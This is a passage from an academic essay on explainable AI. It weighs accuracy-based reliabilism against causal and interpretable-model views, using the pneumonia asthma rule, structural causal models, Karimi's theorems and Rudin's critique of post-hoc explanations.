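The strongest support for the claim that accuracy is enough comes from medicine. Lithium and paracetamol are useful drugs although nobody fully knows why they work, and some well-explained treatments have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. They gave up that belief only after clinical trials refuted it. Several philosophers of medicine infer that a good trial is better evidence than a good explanation, and that doctors should hold a diagnostic model to the same standard as a drug. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls this position reliabilism.

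Reliabilists reply that the model in the pneumonia case was right about the risk under existing care, and that the only error would have been to use it to decide who needs care. They would approve a model only for the task it was tested on, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is sound advice, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ. In the 1990s project, the warning came from a rule that people could read. A trial in which the model decided admissions might also have revealed the danger, but it would have put the asthmatic patients in it at some risk.

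*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a more detailed version, called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. She needn't know how a program calculates chemotherapy doses, provided she has good evidence that it usually gets them right. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence: checks of the program against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results hold when the modelling assumptions change, its record of success and failure in use, and expert judgement.

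Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot justify trust in a black box, because they lead to a regress much like the one Afroogh and colleagues describe. A program P that draws a heat map of a black box A is as opaque to the doctor as A was, so she gains only an attractive picture and an unjustified belief that it represents A. This is a good reason not to take explanations on faith. But reliabilists cannot easily conclude that explanations are worthless, because they think a good record can justify trust in an opaque process. If developers have tested P against models whose workings they know and found it accurate, that record should count in P's favour. Durán and Jongsma themselves include transparency among the things that can add to a system's reliability.

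They also do not think a justified belief settles what to do. They describe a model that detects a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept that the model is accurate, but its prediction cannot resolve their disagreement over which risk to run.

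Grote accepts much of this but doubts that we can learn as much from a trial of a model as from a trial of a drug. If a drug trial included the relevant groups of patients, researchers can often expect the measured effect to hold in ordinary practice. But a model that works at one hospital may fail at another in the same city because the cameras, patients or data labelling differ. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. He also worries that doctors who know only that a model is accurate on average will defer to it without being able to tell when it is wrong about a particular patient.

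Grote objects that Durán and Jongsma's account is vague. They do not say how accurate or robust a medical model must be, and their formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that has been lucky. Grote points out that a model only slightly better than a bad one could pass. In *Response to our reviewers*, a reply that year to earlier commentators, Durán and Jongsma (2021) had said that their list was open to additions, and they welcomed Grote's suggestion that a model should report its uncertainty. That makes their account more flexible, but it does not supply the missing thresholds.

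The Thai case is less damaging to reliabilism than Grote implies. People discovered the problem by trying the system in a real clinic, as reliabilists recommend. A perfect explanation of the network would not have revealed the lighting in a room where it had never been used. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. His point about deference is harder to answer because it concerns single patients rather than averages. It matters most when no doctor reviews the model's output before it affects the patient. Blackman reviews the arguments in medicine and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

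### Physicists and protein clusters

Outside medicine, defenders of black boxes point out how little most of us understand of the science we rely on. A physicist asked why the data show that the Higgs boson exists can offer either a pleasant story that explains nothing or an invitation to study physics for a decade or so. We accept this because physics works. If a bank's model sets a customer's loan limit at $14,200 after weighing billions of numbers, why should we demand an explanation in a few sentences when we don't demand one from physicists? Perhaps lending is as complicated as physics, and we have only recently had enough data to find out.

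The comparison shows that not everybody has to be able to follow an explanation, but it does not show that we can do without people who can. Thousands of physicists understand the argument for the Higgs boson well enough to find mistakes in it, and outsiders rely on their willingness to do so. If no one can follow how the bank's model reaches its limits, the customer loses that safeguard and can rely only on the model's record.

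A companion thought experiment is meant to show that making a model explainable can reduce its accuracy. A program looks for cancerous cells in microscope images and can use either of two protein clusters. Cluster A identifies cancer with an AUC of 0.99 but looks harmless even to a skilled oncologist. Cluster B has an AUC of 0.989 and looks ugly, black and cancerous. The two occur together in nearly every true case. A doctor who sees that the program gives slightly more weight to A may call its explanation wrong and ask the developers to favour B. If they comply, the program becomes more "explainable" but slightly less accurate, which eventually harms some patient. On this argument, anyone who rejects this small loss of accuracy should be even less willing to accept an unknown loss for explainability in general.

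One reader seems right to answer that the program that favours A already has an explanation, provided that the difference between 0.99 and 0.989 is real and not noise. Its developers can point to the cluster, show how often it accompanies cancer, and show that it does slightly better than B. The doctor objects because she dislikes the look of it. The story counts against the demand that explanations match people's expectations, a demand that Freiesleben and König also reject.

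An oncologist's suspicion of cluster A might still be worth a few hours of investigation. Grote describes a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. If cluster A were an accident of how one laboratory prepared its slides, it too could score 0.99 on that laboratory's test cases, and the oncologist would have been right to find it odd.

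A program that is more accurate in testing can save lives only if doctors use it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* disputes the charge that putting interpretability before accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have to take this preference seriously.

### What a test score takes for granted

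A test score estimates E[L(y, f(x))], the average loss L of the model f on cases drawn from some population. Breiman notes that the theory behind such estimates assumes only one thing about the data, that all cases are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. The average loss depends on the population and the loss function as well as on f, so even accuracy, which looks like the most objective standard available, is not a property of the model alone.

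Judging a model by its predictive accuracy assumes that the test data come from the population on which the model will be used. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, considers this reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where findings last because researchers confirm them in different situations. In his example, laboratories running quite different experiments have repeatedly found that many neurons in a primate's visual cortex respond best to bars of light at a particular angle. Testing a model on a held-out tenth of one experiment's data does not provide that kind of confirmation.

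Accuracy on a test sample can mislead in business too. Hoadley observed that the sample usually comes from the current population, while a lender cares about future borrowers. Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months for this reason. Hoadley once tested a credit model on samples taken one, two and three years later, and it kept its lead over a smaller, more traditional model in all of them. When conditions change, Breiman proposed gathering data in the new setting and fitting the model again. That works when the world changes slowly and mistakes do little harm, but in the pneumonia case the new data would have included the deaths of patients whom the hospital had sent home.

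The loss has to reflect what people care about, and a simple error rate often does not. Predicting survival for all 155 hepatitis patients is right 79.4 percent of the time but misses every death. Hoadley gives the example of a card company whose staff may have time to investigate only 0.5 percent of transactions. The company wants the fraud model that saves the most money from the few cases it flags, which may not be the model with the fewest misclassifications over all transactions. To find out, the company has to decide what to count before it runs the test.

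## The case for fidelity to the process that generated the data

Cox objected to Breiman that held-out cases come from the old conditions, so a forecaster who faces new conditions needs to understand the underlying process. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to explanations. They think there is a right explanation, just as there is a right prediction, and that the system's causal structure determines it. If so, researchers disagree about explanations largely because they have neglected causal structure, which is the only thing that could settle their disputes.

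### A causal model with three variables

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the structural causal model, the usual way of writing down causal structure. It consists of a set V of variables to account for, a set U of background factors taken as given, an equation for each variable in V that computes it from its causes, and a probability distribution over U.

We can reduce the pneumonia case to three variables, using invented numbers. Let A stand for asthma, C for intensive care and D for death, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

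A = U₁

C = A

D = 1 if U₂ < 12 + 5A − 9C, and 0 otherwise

U₁ is whatever determines who has asthma. U₂ is a patient's resilience, which is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and unrelated to U₁. Patients die if their resilience is below a threshold, which asthma raises and intensive care lowers. Doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care, and nobody else.

The simplest query, an observational one, is how often patients with asthma die. Their threshold is 12 + 5 − 9 = 8, so 8 percent of them die, compared with 12 percent of the others. A predictor trained on the hospital's records would learn this pattern.

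An interventional query is about the effect of changing something. Suppose the hospital stopped giving anyone intensive care. We replace the equation C = A with C = 0, which Pearl writes as do(C = 0), and leave the other equations alone. The threshold for patients with asthma rises to 17, so 17 percent of them die. Nobody could have learned this number from the records, because every patient with asthma received intensive care.

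A counterfactual query is about what would have happened in a case whose outcome we already know, had something been different. Take a woman with asthma who survived in intensive care. Because she survived, we know her resilience is at least 8. We keep that fact, set C to 0 and recompute. She would have died if her resilience is between 8 and 17, which has a probability of 9/92, or about 10 percent. This is lower than 17 percent because we know she is not among the frailest patients.

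### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi's *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) makes the boldest claim for such models. Karimi sorts the demands people make of XAI into six questions. He treats two about the data as observational: what explains their distribution, and what underlying factors generate them. He treats two about the model as interventional: how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work. He treats the last two, about a decision, as counterfactual: why the model made it, and why it would have differed for another input.

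He then defines an answer as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model, M, predicts. His sufficiency theorem is that anyone with full access to M can answer all six questions accurately and completely. The proof works much as the hospital example did, because M's equations and the distribution of U determine the distribution of the data, the effect of any intervention and the answer to any counterfactual. Since he has already defined right answers as those that match M's predictions, the theorem adds little to what Pearl's framework guarantees.

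In the necessity theorem, Karimi concludes that a rival model that differs from M in at least one equation or in the distribution of U must get at least one of the six questions wrong. But just before the theorem, he assumes that any two different causal models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions. With that assumption, the proof takes two lines. Because the rival differs from M, it answers some question differently, and that answer is wrong because M's answers are right by definition.

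In a longer proof in the appendix, Karimi goes through the six questions and argues that the observed distribution alone cannot answer them. For example, X and Y may be correlated because Z causes both, or because X causes Z and Z causes Y, and we cannot tell which from observational data. (His third example, in which X and Y both cause Z, doesn't work, because X and Y would then be uncorrelated unless someone had selected the cases by their value of Z.) The argument gives a good reason to want some causal knowledge, but it does not show that anyone needs all of M.

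The assumption needs restricting too. Suppose we measure resilience from 0 to 1,000 and multiply the threshold by ten. This changes an equation and the distribution of U, but every patient has the same outcome as before. Unless the assumption excludes such harmless rewritings, it counts them as mistakes about the underlying factors. Karimi defends the assumption for models that imply the same observed correlations but disagree about the direction of a causal arrow. We can tell those models apart by intervening, as he says, but his defence does not cover models that agree about every arrow.

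Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology. He calls the theorems a "normative ideal" and compares M to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers can approximate but never have. But researchers can use held-out error to tell which of two classifiers is closer to that optimum. If two causal models imply the same distribution of records, more records cannot show which is closer to M, so researchers need experiments or causal assumptions. The theorems give XAI a precise target, which many of its methods lack, but the claim that explanations should aim at it comes from the definition, not the proofs.

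In a section on alternative views, Karimi considers whether structural causal models suit the way people explain things. People think in terms of objects and forces and ask, for example, what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express with a fixed list of variables. He suggests adding more abstract layers of variables and leaves open whether that will be enough. In an appendix, he says that structural causal models are only one principled framework and that his main position is that XAI questions are "inherently causal". That position is more modest than the necessity theorem and can be defended without the theorem.

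### Whether every explanation is causal

David Watson, a critic of the field's conceptual foundations, defends a similar claim with the example of Jack, a patient whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, but the company that licenses the software will say only that the model is very accurate. Watson thinks Jack and his doctor want to know what caused the diagnosis. He borrows three conditions from the philosopher James Woodward, who treats explanation in general as information about what would change an outcome. The generalisations and facts in an explanation must be at least roughly true. They must imply that the outcome occurs when someone sets the relevant variables to their actual values, and they must correctly describe some other setting that would produce a different outcome.

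Suppose the model would no longer give its diagnosis if someone lowered Jack's recorded heart rate and left his other data alone. Jack's heart rate then explains the diagnosis in Woodward's sense. Watson argues that feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and rule lists are all meant to provide information of this kind. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, hesitates to say that a model's inputs "cause" its outputs, because philosophers usually classify software as an abstract object. This doesn't weaken Watson's argument much, because Buijsman agrees that the output would change if the input did, and that the techniques of causal inference therefore apply.

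Such causes are easy to find in a model that stays fixed, involves no randomness and can be run on any input, because there are no hidden causes and we can observe the counterfactual by running the model again. None of this is true of Jack's body. Watson insists on keeping explanations of the model separate from explanations of the disease. His thesis therefore gives researchers a common language for both, but the right explanation of the model can still differ from the right explanation of the disease.

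Some requests for explanation don't seem to be about causes. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, uses a model that predicts strokes to distinguish four things someone might want explained. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features the model associated with it, and a scientist wants to know which features are associated with strokes themselves. Both need only associations. However, an insurer worried about customers gaming the model wants to know how changing an input would change the prediction, and a patient wants to know what would lower her risk of having a stroke.

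Freiesleben also argues that the audience helps determine which explanation is good but does not affect what counts as an explanation. If he is right, a standard of correctness need not mention the audience. But someone must first specify whether the explanation is of the model or the world, and whether it concerns associations or causes.

### Whose causal model?

Karimi's theorems refer to "the" true causal model, but his paper involves two. One describes the world that produced the data. The other describes the network, with its layers and outputs as variables and the input as background. He assigns questions about bias in the environment to the first model and questions about architecture to the second. Yet his sufficiency theorem is about the "unique true" model of the data-generating process, and its proof includes the network's hidden layers among the variables. We could combine the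 two into one large model, but the difficulties with the network would still be very different from those with the world.

The network's developers already have all of its equations. If the true causal model is sufficient for a complete explanation, the list of parameters is one, and the network was never a black box. Karimi recognises part of this problem. He describes mechanistic interpretability as successful causal discovery on the network's computations, but adds that nobody can follow billions of tiny steps, so researchers have to group them into a few meaningful variables.

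Buijsman gives an example of such grouping. Researchers gave Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a price and asked it to say yes only if the price lay between two bounds. They then tested small causal models, with at most two intermediate variables, as descriptions of its internal workings. These captured Alpaca's behaviour in 85 percent of test cases. But Karimi accepts that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone, and that the right level of detail depends on the audience. So a network can have more than one simplified causal model that people can use as an explanation, even if its low-level causal model is unique.

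Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take another causal position in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that evidence about a network's internals identifies a class of explanations that fit it equally well, "not a unique ground truth". Suppose researchers find internal activity that predicts when a language model will refuse a request. Something in an earlier layer may be producing both the activity and the refusals. If altering the activity changes the refusals, the researchers have found a cause, but only for the prompts they tested, and other mechanisms may produce refusals too. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, so that only someone with a magnet can tell which one is magnetised.

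Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used and which alternatives they have not ruled out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) would require authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it and test at least one central assumption. Its slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a proposed circuit may reproduce a network's behaviour very well and still be only one of several circuits that would do so.

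Researchers who agree that an explanation should be causal can still disagree about whether an action's effect on the prediction or on actual repayment matters. In earlier work, Karimi and others looked for the smallest action that would change a lender's decision, allowing for side effects such as the higher salary that may follow a degree. Freiesleben objects that applicants may then get advice on how to game the predictor. He and his co-authors would recommend only actions that improve the applicant's ability to repay. A causal model can supply both recommendations, but it cannot determine which one the applicant should get.

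### Learning about the world from a predictor

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) propose a less ambitious programme, which doesn't need the true causal model. In their example, a researcher named Laura studies how Portuguese pupils' language skills relate to their maths skills, using grades from 0 to 20 in both subjects. She first fits a straight line and can read directly from its equation that each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in maths. She then trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes of the pupils. This reduces the mean squared error on test cases from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of the network's individual weights corresponds to anything about the pupils.

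Freiesleben and colleagues advise Laura to begin with a question about the world and ask whether even a perfect predictor could answer it. Her question is what maths grade to expect from a pupil with a given Portuguese grade p. The perfect predictor m depends on the loss: for squared error, m(x) is the average maths grade of all pupils with attributes x. If Laura averages m(X) over pupils whose Portuguese grade is p, she gets

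E[m(X) | Portuguese grade = p],

which is exactly the quantity she wanted. She then does the same with her real network and real data. Researchers call the resulting curve a conditional partial dependence plot.

Other methods can answer other questions in the same way. A conditional form of permutation importance estimates how much worse predictions would be without a feature, and conditional Shapley values estimate a feature's fair share in predicting one case. Freiesleben and colleagues find no existing method for some reasonable questions. They also advise against using a model when a direct calculation would be more reliable. Laura, for example, could average the recorded maths grades. The network is more useful when pupils' attributes are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future.

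Laura's curve can be wrong for two reasons. The model error is the gap between the curve for the perfect predictor and the curve for her network. The estimation error arises because she averages the network's predictions over a finite sample of pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network. Laura can be fairly confident about Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but few pupils have grades outside that range, and the true curve there may be far from her estimate. Her confidence band also assumes that the learning algorithm would find the perfect predictor on average over many training sets, which she cannot test.

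Molnar, Freiesleben and König work out these errors for two popular methods, one of which is the partial dependence plot. To find the plot's value at age 80, a researcher sets every patient's age to 80, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the model's predictions. The ground truth is the curve she would get if she used the real relationship between features and outcome instead of the model. A single trained model doesn't show how much the curve depends on the particular training sample, so Molnar and colleagues recommend training the model several times and including the variation between the resulting curves in the confidence interval.

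Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error further, into bias and variance from the model and from the estimate. In simulations where they knew the true curve, they found that plotting the effects on the model's own training data added negligible bias, despite the theoretical risk, and that the larger sample usually mattered more. Averaging over several models trained on different parts of the data also helped, especially when the models overfitted. Results like these give researchers the measurable distance from a right answer that Moshkovitz and colleagues found missing in XAI, but only for methods with a defined target.

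Even the right answer, however, is usually just an association. Watson takes methods that respect the correlations between features to reveal causes in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that, without further assumptions, such methods reveal only associations. Laura cannot learn from her curve whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' maths grades. A partial dependence plot does show a causal effect if the model predicts optimally and the other features satisfy Pearl's backdoor criterion, which requires them to block every non-causal route between the feature and the outcome. But Laura would need causal knowledge from elsewhere to know that the other features meet this criterion.

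### Working without the true model

The obvious objection to making causal structure the standard is that hardly anyone knows it. Buijsman describes several ways of learning causal graphs from data, but their record is not encouraging. Researchers ran one method, which used neural networks, 100 times on the same dataset. It found one true arrow in 54 runs and pointed it the wrong way in 35. It found other true arrows in anywhere from 4 to 92 runs. It also included one false arrow in 95 runs, so even an arrow that turns up in almost every run may be false.

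Extracting a causal model from an accurate predictor doesn't solve the problem. Buijsman points out that a causal model taken from the pneumonia predictor would still show asthma lowering the risk of death. He attributes this to confounding by the level of care, though strictly speaking care is a step between asthma and death, not a common cause of both. In the three-variable example, asthma does lower mortality, from 12 to 8 percent, as long as doctors keep sending these patients to intensive care. The extracted model fails to predict what would happen without that care. Fidelity to the data-generating process therefore also depends on which intervention the user has in mind.

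Karimi concedes most of the objection. Hidden common causes can cause the algorithms to give wrong results, the data they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited observational data may not settle the direction of some arrows. He replies that researchers should face this hard problem openly instead of inventing more methods that nobody can evaluate. He argues that approximate causal models are still useful because a change in the environment typically alters one mechanism and leaves the others intact. For instance, if a hospital changes its admission policy, we can replace the equation for C and keep the one for D.

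When researchers already know which variables influence which, machine learning can help them estimate how strongly. Buijsman describes double machine learning, in which one model predicts the outcome from the background variables and another predicts the treatment. The relation between the two models' prediction errors gives an estimate of the treatment's effect. Researchers studying oil spills had to supply the causal graph themselves, but with this technique they found that chemical dispersants helped oil break down in very salty water and hindered it in less salty water.

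Karimi also accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases, and that the causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's aim. This makes his position more practical, but it also means that most users don't need the complete causal model that his necessity theorem requires. The leaders of the 1990s pneumonia project had no complete causal model of the disease, but they needed only one fact about hospital practice to see why the asthma rule was dangerous.

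## The case for structure that people can understand

The leaders of the pneumonia project could ask doctors about the asthma rule only because they could read it. Some researchers conclude that a model nobody can understand has not been explained, even if it is accurate and reflects real patterns in the world.

### From Michie's criteria to Lipton's

In *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), the computer scientist Donald Michie set out three criteria for learning programs. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also put what it has learned into symbolic form, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the program to teach its findings to a person, who must then do the task better than someone who studied only the training data.

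Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, think most modern machine learning fits the weak criterion. Accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so definitions of the field from the 1990s kept only accuracy. They propose to measure a program's comprehensibility much as schools test reading, by having people study it briefly and averaging their scores on questions about what follows from it. In their trial, people who could not work out a relation from examples were able to apply the definition a program had learned. However, Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that some learned theories left people worse off than studying alone.

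Michie's ultra-strong criterion is about a model's effect on a learner, while Lipton describes properties of the model that might make such learning possible. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if a person can put into words what every input, parameter and step means. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

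A model can have one property without the other. A formula with three inputs is easy to work through, but it means little to a reader who doesn't know what the inputs stand for. Simulatability also depends on how much of the model a reader wants to follow. Anyone can trace one prediction through a decision tree that is twenty yes-or-no questions deep, but nobody could read the whole tree, because it can have over a million endpoints.

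### A rule list and a sum

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a model that is easy to read in full. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. This looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from data by searching for the rule list f that minimises

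(share of training cases f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from one Florida county, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three rules leave it out too, but a judge who read them would see that at once.

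Rules with sharp cut-offs are a crude way to handle quantities such as temperature. A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

In the pneumonia model, E[y] is the probability of death, p, and g turns it into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The baseline is β₀, and each f is the curve for one feature. If all the curves are straight lines, this is ordinary logistic regression. If we ignore the ten terms for pairs of features, a doctor can read the age curve without knowing anything else about the patient.

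Caruana and colleagues give a baseline of −2.197, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk. Take a woman of 86 with a temperature above 41.5°C, whose other scores happen to cancel out. Her age adds 0.35. The fever adds at least 1, so we can use 1:

−2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.847

p = 1/(1 + e^0.847) ≈ 0.30

Her predicted risk of death is 30 percent. Without the fever, it would have been about 14 percent. If she also had asthma and the asthma graph gave her −0.3, the total would fall to −1.147 and the risk to 24 percent. (The −0.3 is invented, because Caruana and colleagues show the asthma score only as a graph.) A doctor can accept the score for fever, reject the one for asthma and calculate how that changes the predicted risk.

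The curves can also expose oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve showed high risk at very low and very high rates but was flat between 40 and 120. The researchers found no recorded heart rates in that range. Apparently, hospital staff had considered those rates normal and entered them as zero. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues assume that less readable models learn similar jumps without anyone noticing.

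### How the asthma rule came to light

The rule-learning system of the 1990s produced the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x). Nobody saw this rule in the neural network, but the team inferred that the network must have learned it too, since the less accurate rule-learning system had found it in the data. They could also see it in their logistic regression, as a negative weight on asthma, and it reappeared two decades later in the additive model.

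Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that after the system learned the rule, the team asked the doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. These patients received aggressive treatment, and they probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. Explaining the rule took medical knowledge, although, as Caruana remarks, nobody needed a medical background to question it.

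The team knew they could repair the network by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabeling every asthmatic patient as having died. None of these would have dealt with patterns they hadn't found, so they used models such as logistic regression, whose asthma weight they could change by hand. Later evidence supports their caution. The additive model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana says the same of heart disease. The rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, but he believes the neural network had learned both patterns.

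The benefit of editing a model is less clear. Caruana and colleagues report no test of an edited model and no results for patients. Setting the asthma graph to zero means that asthma adds nothing to the predicted risk, although the doctors thought it dangerous. Researchers cannot estimate a better number from the records, because most patients with asthma received prompt treatment. The graphs for related features, such as wheezing, may also reflect some of the same pattern, and editing the asthma graph does not change them. Readability helped the team find the mistake, but correcting it would take medical knowledge that is not in the data.

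Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to predict costs under existing care should keep the pattern, because it makes the predictions more accurate.

### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

The team could have kept the network and added a post-hoc explanation, but Rudin opposes this for high-stakes decisions. She argues that if an explanation agreed with the black box on every input, we could use the explanation and discard the black box. So if we do need the black box, any simpler model used to explain it must be wrong about it for some inputs. Rudin thinks people can't trust an explanation that agrees with the black box only 90 percent of the time.

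Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the first part of this argument into a theorem. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Functions that agree on every input have the same shortest program, so an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. A network with millions of parameters may still have a simple and perfect explanation, because a short program might compute the same function. Rudin would say that we should then use the short program. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate within a limited region, which is all that LIME attempts.

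A user can deal with part of the 90 percent problem by running both models on the same case and discarding the explanation if they disagree. But Rudin considers it a more important objection that two models can produce the same answer in different ways. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A stand-in could therefore reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did. She would call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' view of them as statistics.

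She proposes using an interpretable model from the start instead. This has little downside if the model predicts about as well as the black box, as she has usually found, though *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model.

### Explanations as idealizations

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that post-hoc explanations work differently from the black box and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that they can still provide real understanding, because many good scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, treats the molecules as if they did not interact. Physicists have a more accurate equation that accounts for the interactions, but a student who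 learns the ideal gas law still comes to understand something about gases.

Some idealizations are much further from the truth. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a model in which sharing benefits the giver in the long run because the favour is returned. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the effect of sharing.

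Fleisher thinks LIME's inaccuracies can be useful in the same way. Its linear formula is simple enough to understand. It greys out parts of an image to mark them as making no important difference to the output. It also focuses on small changes to a case, which are the ones a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

However, the last two benefits are in tension. If LIME gives a feature no weight, the feature may be irrelevant, or it may matter a great deal when it changes by more than a small amount, and the user sees the same zero either way. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops being accurate, but a loan applicant has no similar guide to when LIME's explanations fail. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features matter most, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He asks us to judge explanations by the evidence for them, as we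 judge scientific models. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a simplified explanation can never help, but Rudin can still reply that we don't need an idealized account of a black box if a readable model would do the same job.

### Looking for algorithms inside networks

Nobody knows how to build a large language model (LLM) whose structure people can understand. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for LLMs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find understandable structure in existing networks.

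Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe the aim as extracting human-understandable algorithms from a network's structure. A complete explanation identifies both the algorithm and where the network carries it out. In their example, a vision network recognises rectangles by using some parts to detect edges, others to detect right angles, and a final part to check that there are four right angles. The circuit for indirect objects, mentioned earlier, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A readable algorithm for this would be to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

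Some researchers look for a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then try to work out what its components represent. Others first propose an algorithm, then look for groups of neurons whose activity could correspond to its variables. To test the match, they change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network and compare the outputs. The small causal models that researchers tested on Alpaca came from this second approach.

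Such tests partly answer Rudin's complaint about the COMPAS stand-in, because they check the intermediate steps as well as the final answers. But they are not strict enough to single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and found many incompatible ones that passed perfectly.

### How many features, and which readers

Critics object that interpretable models are often unreadable too. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even one with few inputs is hard to understand if those inputs are heavily engineered, such as complicated mixtures of the original measurements.

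Rudin can accept all of this, because she defines interpretability by constraints that suit the subject, such as a limit on size or a requirement that risk never falls as a certain variable rises. She also insists on features that mean something to people. But her requirements exclude some models that their makers call intelligible. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for an expert to examine one by one. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a patient's score, and say that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient.

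For one patient, whose predicted probability was 93 percent, the six largest terms were four counts of hospital stays and two drugs. Together they added about 1.5 points, but getting from the baseline to 93 percent takes nearly 5, and no other term added more than 0.19. A doctor would therefore have to read well over a dozen more terms to account for the prediction. Each score is exactly what the model used, which LIME can't guarantee, but a long list of small contributions is hard to take in.

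Another objection is that comprehensibility varies with the reader. Muggleton and colleagues illustrate their reading test with a short program in which p1 holds between X and Y if X is Y's father or mother, and p holds between X and Y if p1 links X to some Z and Z to Y. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p holds between John and Harry, because p means "grandparent". Most people would work this out faster if the program used the words "parent" and "grandparent", even with the same logic. In their experiments, both anonymous names and a program's complexity affected how well people understood it.

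Muggleton and colleagues account for variation among people by defining a program's comprehensibility relative to a particular population. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he points out that people's abilities are limited, which limits how much they can disagree. No reader could work through billions of parameters. These are good replies to the charge that comprehensibility is too vague to study, but they imply that it isn't a property of the model alone.

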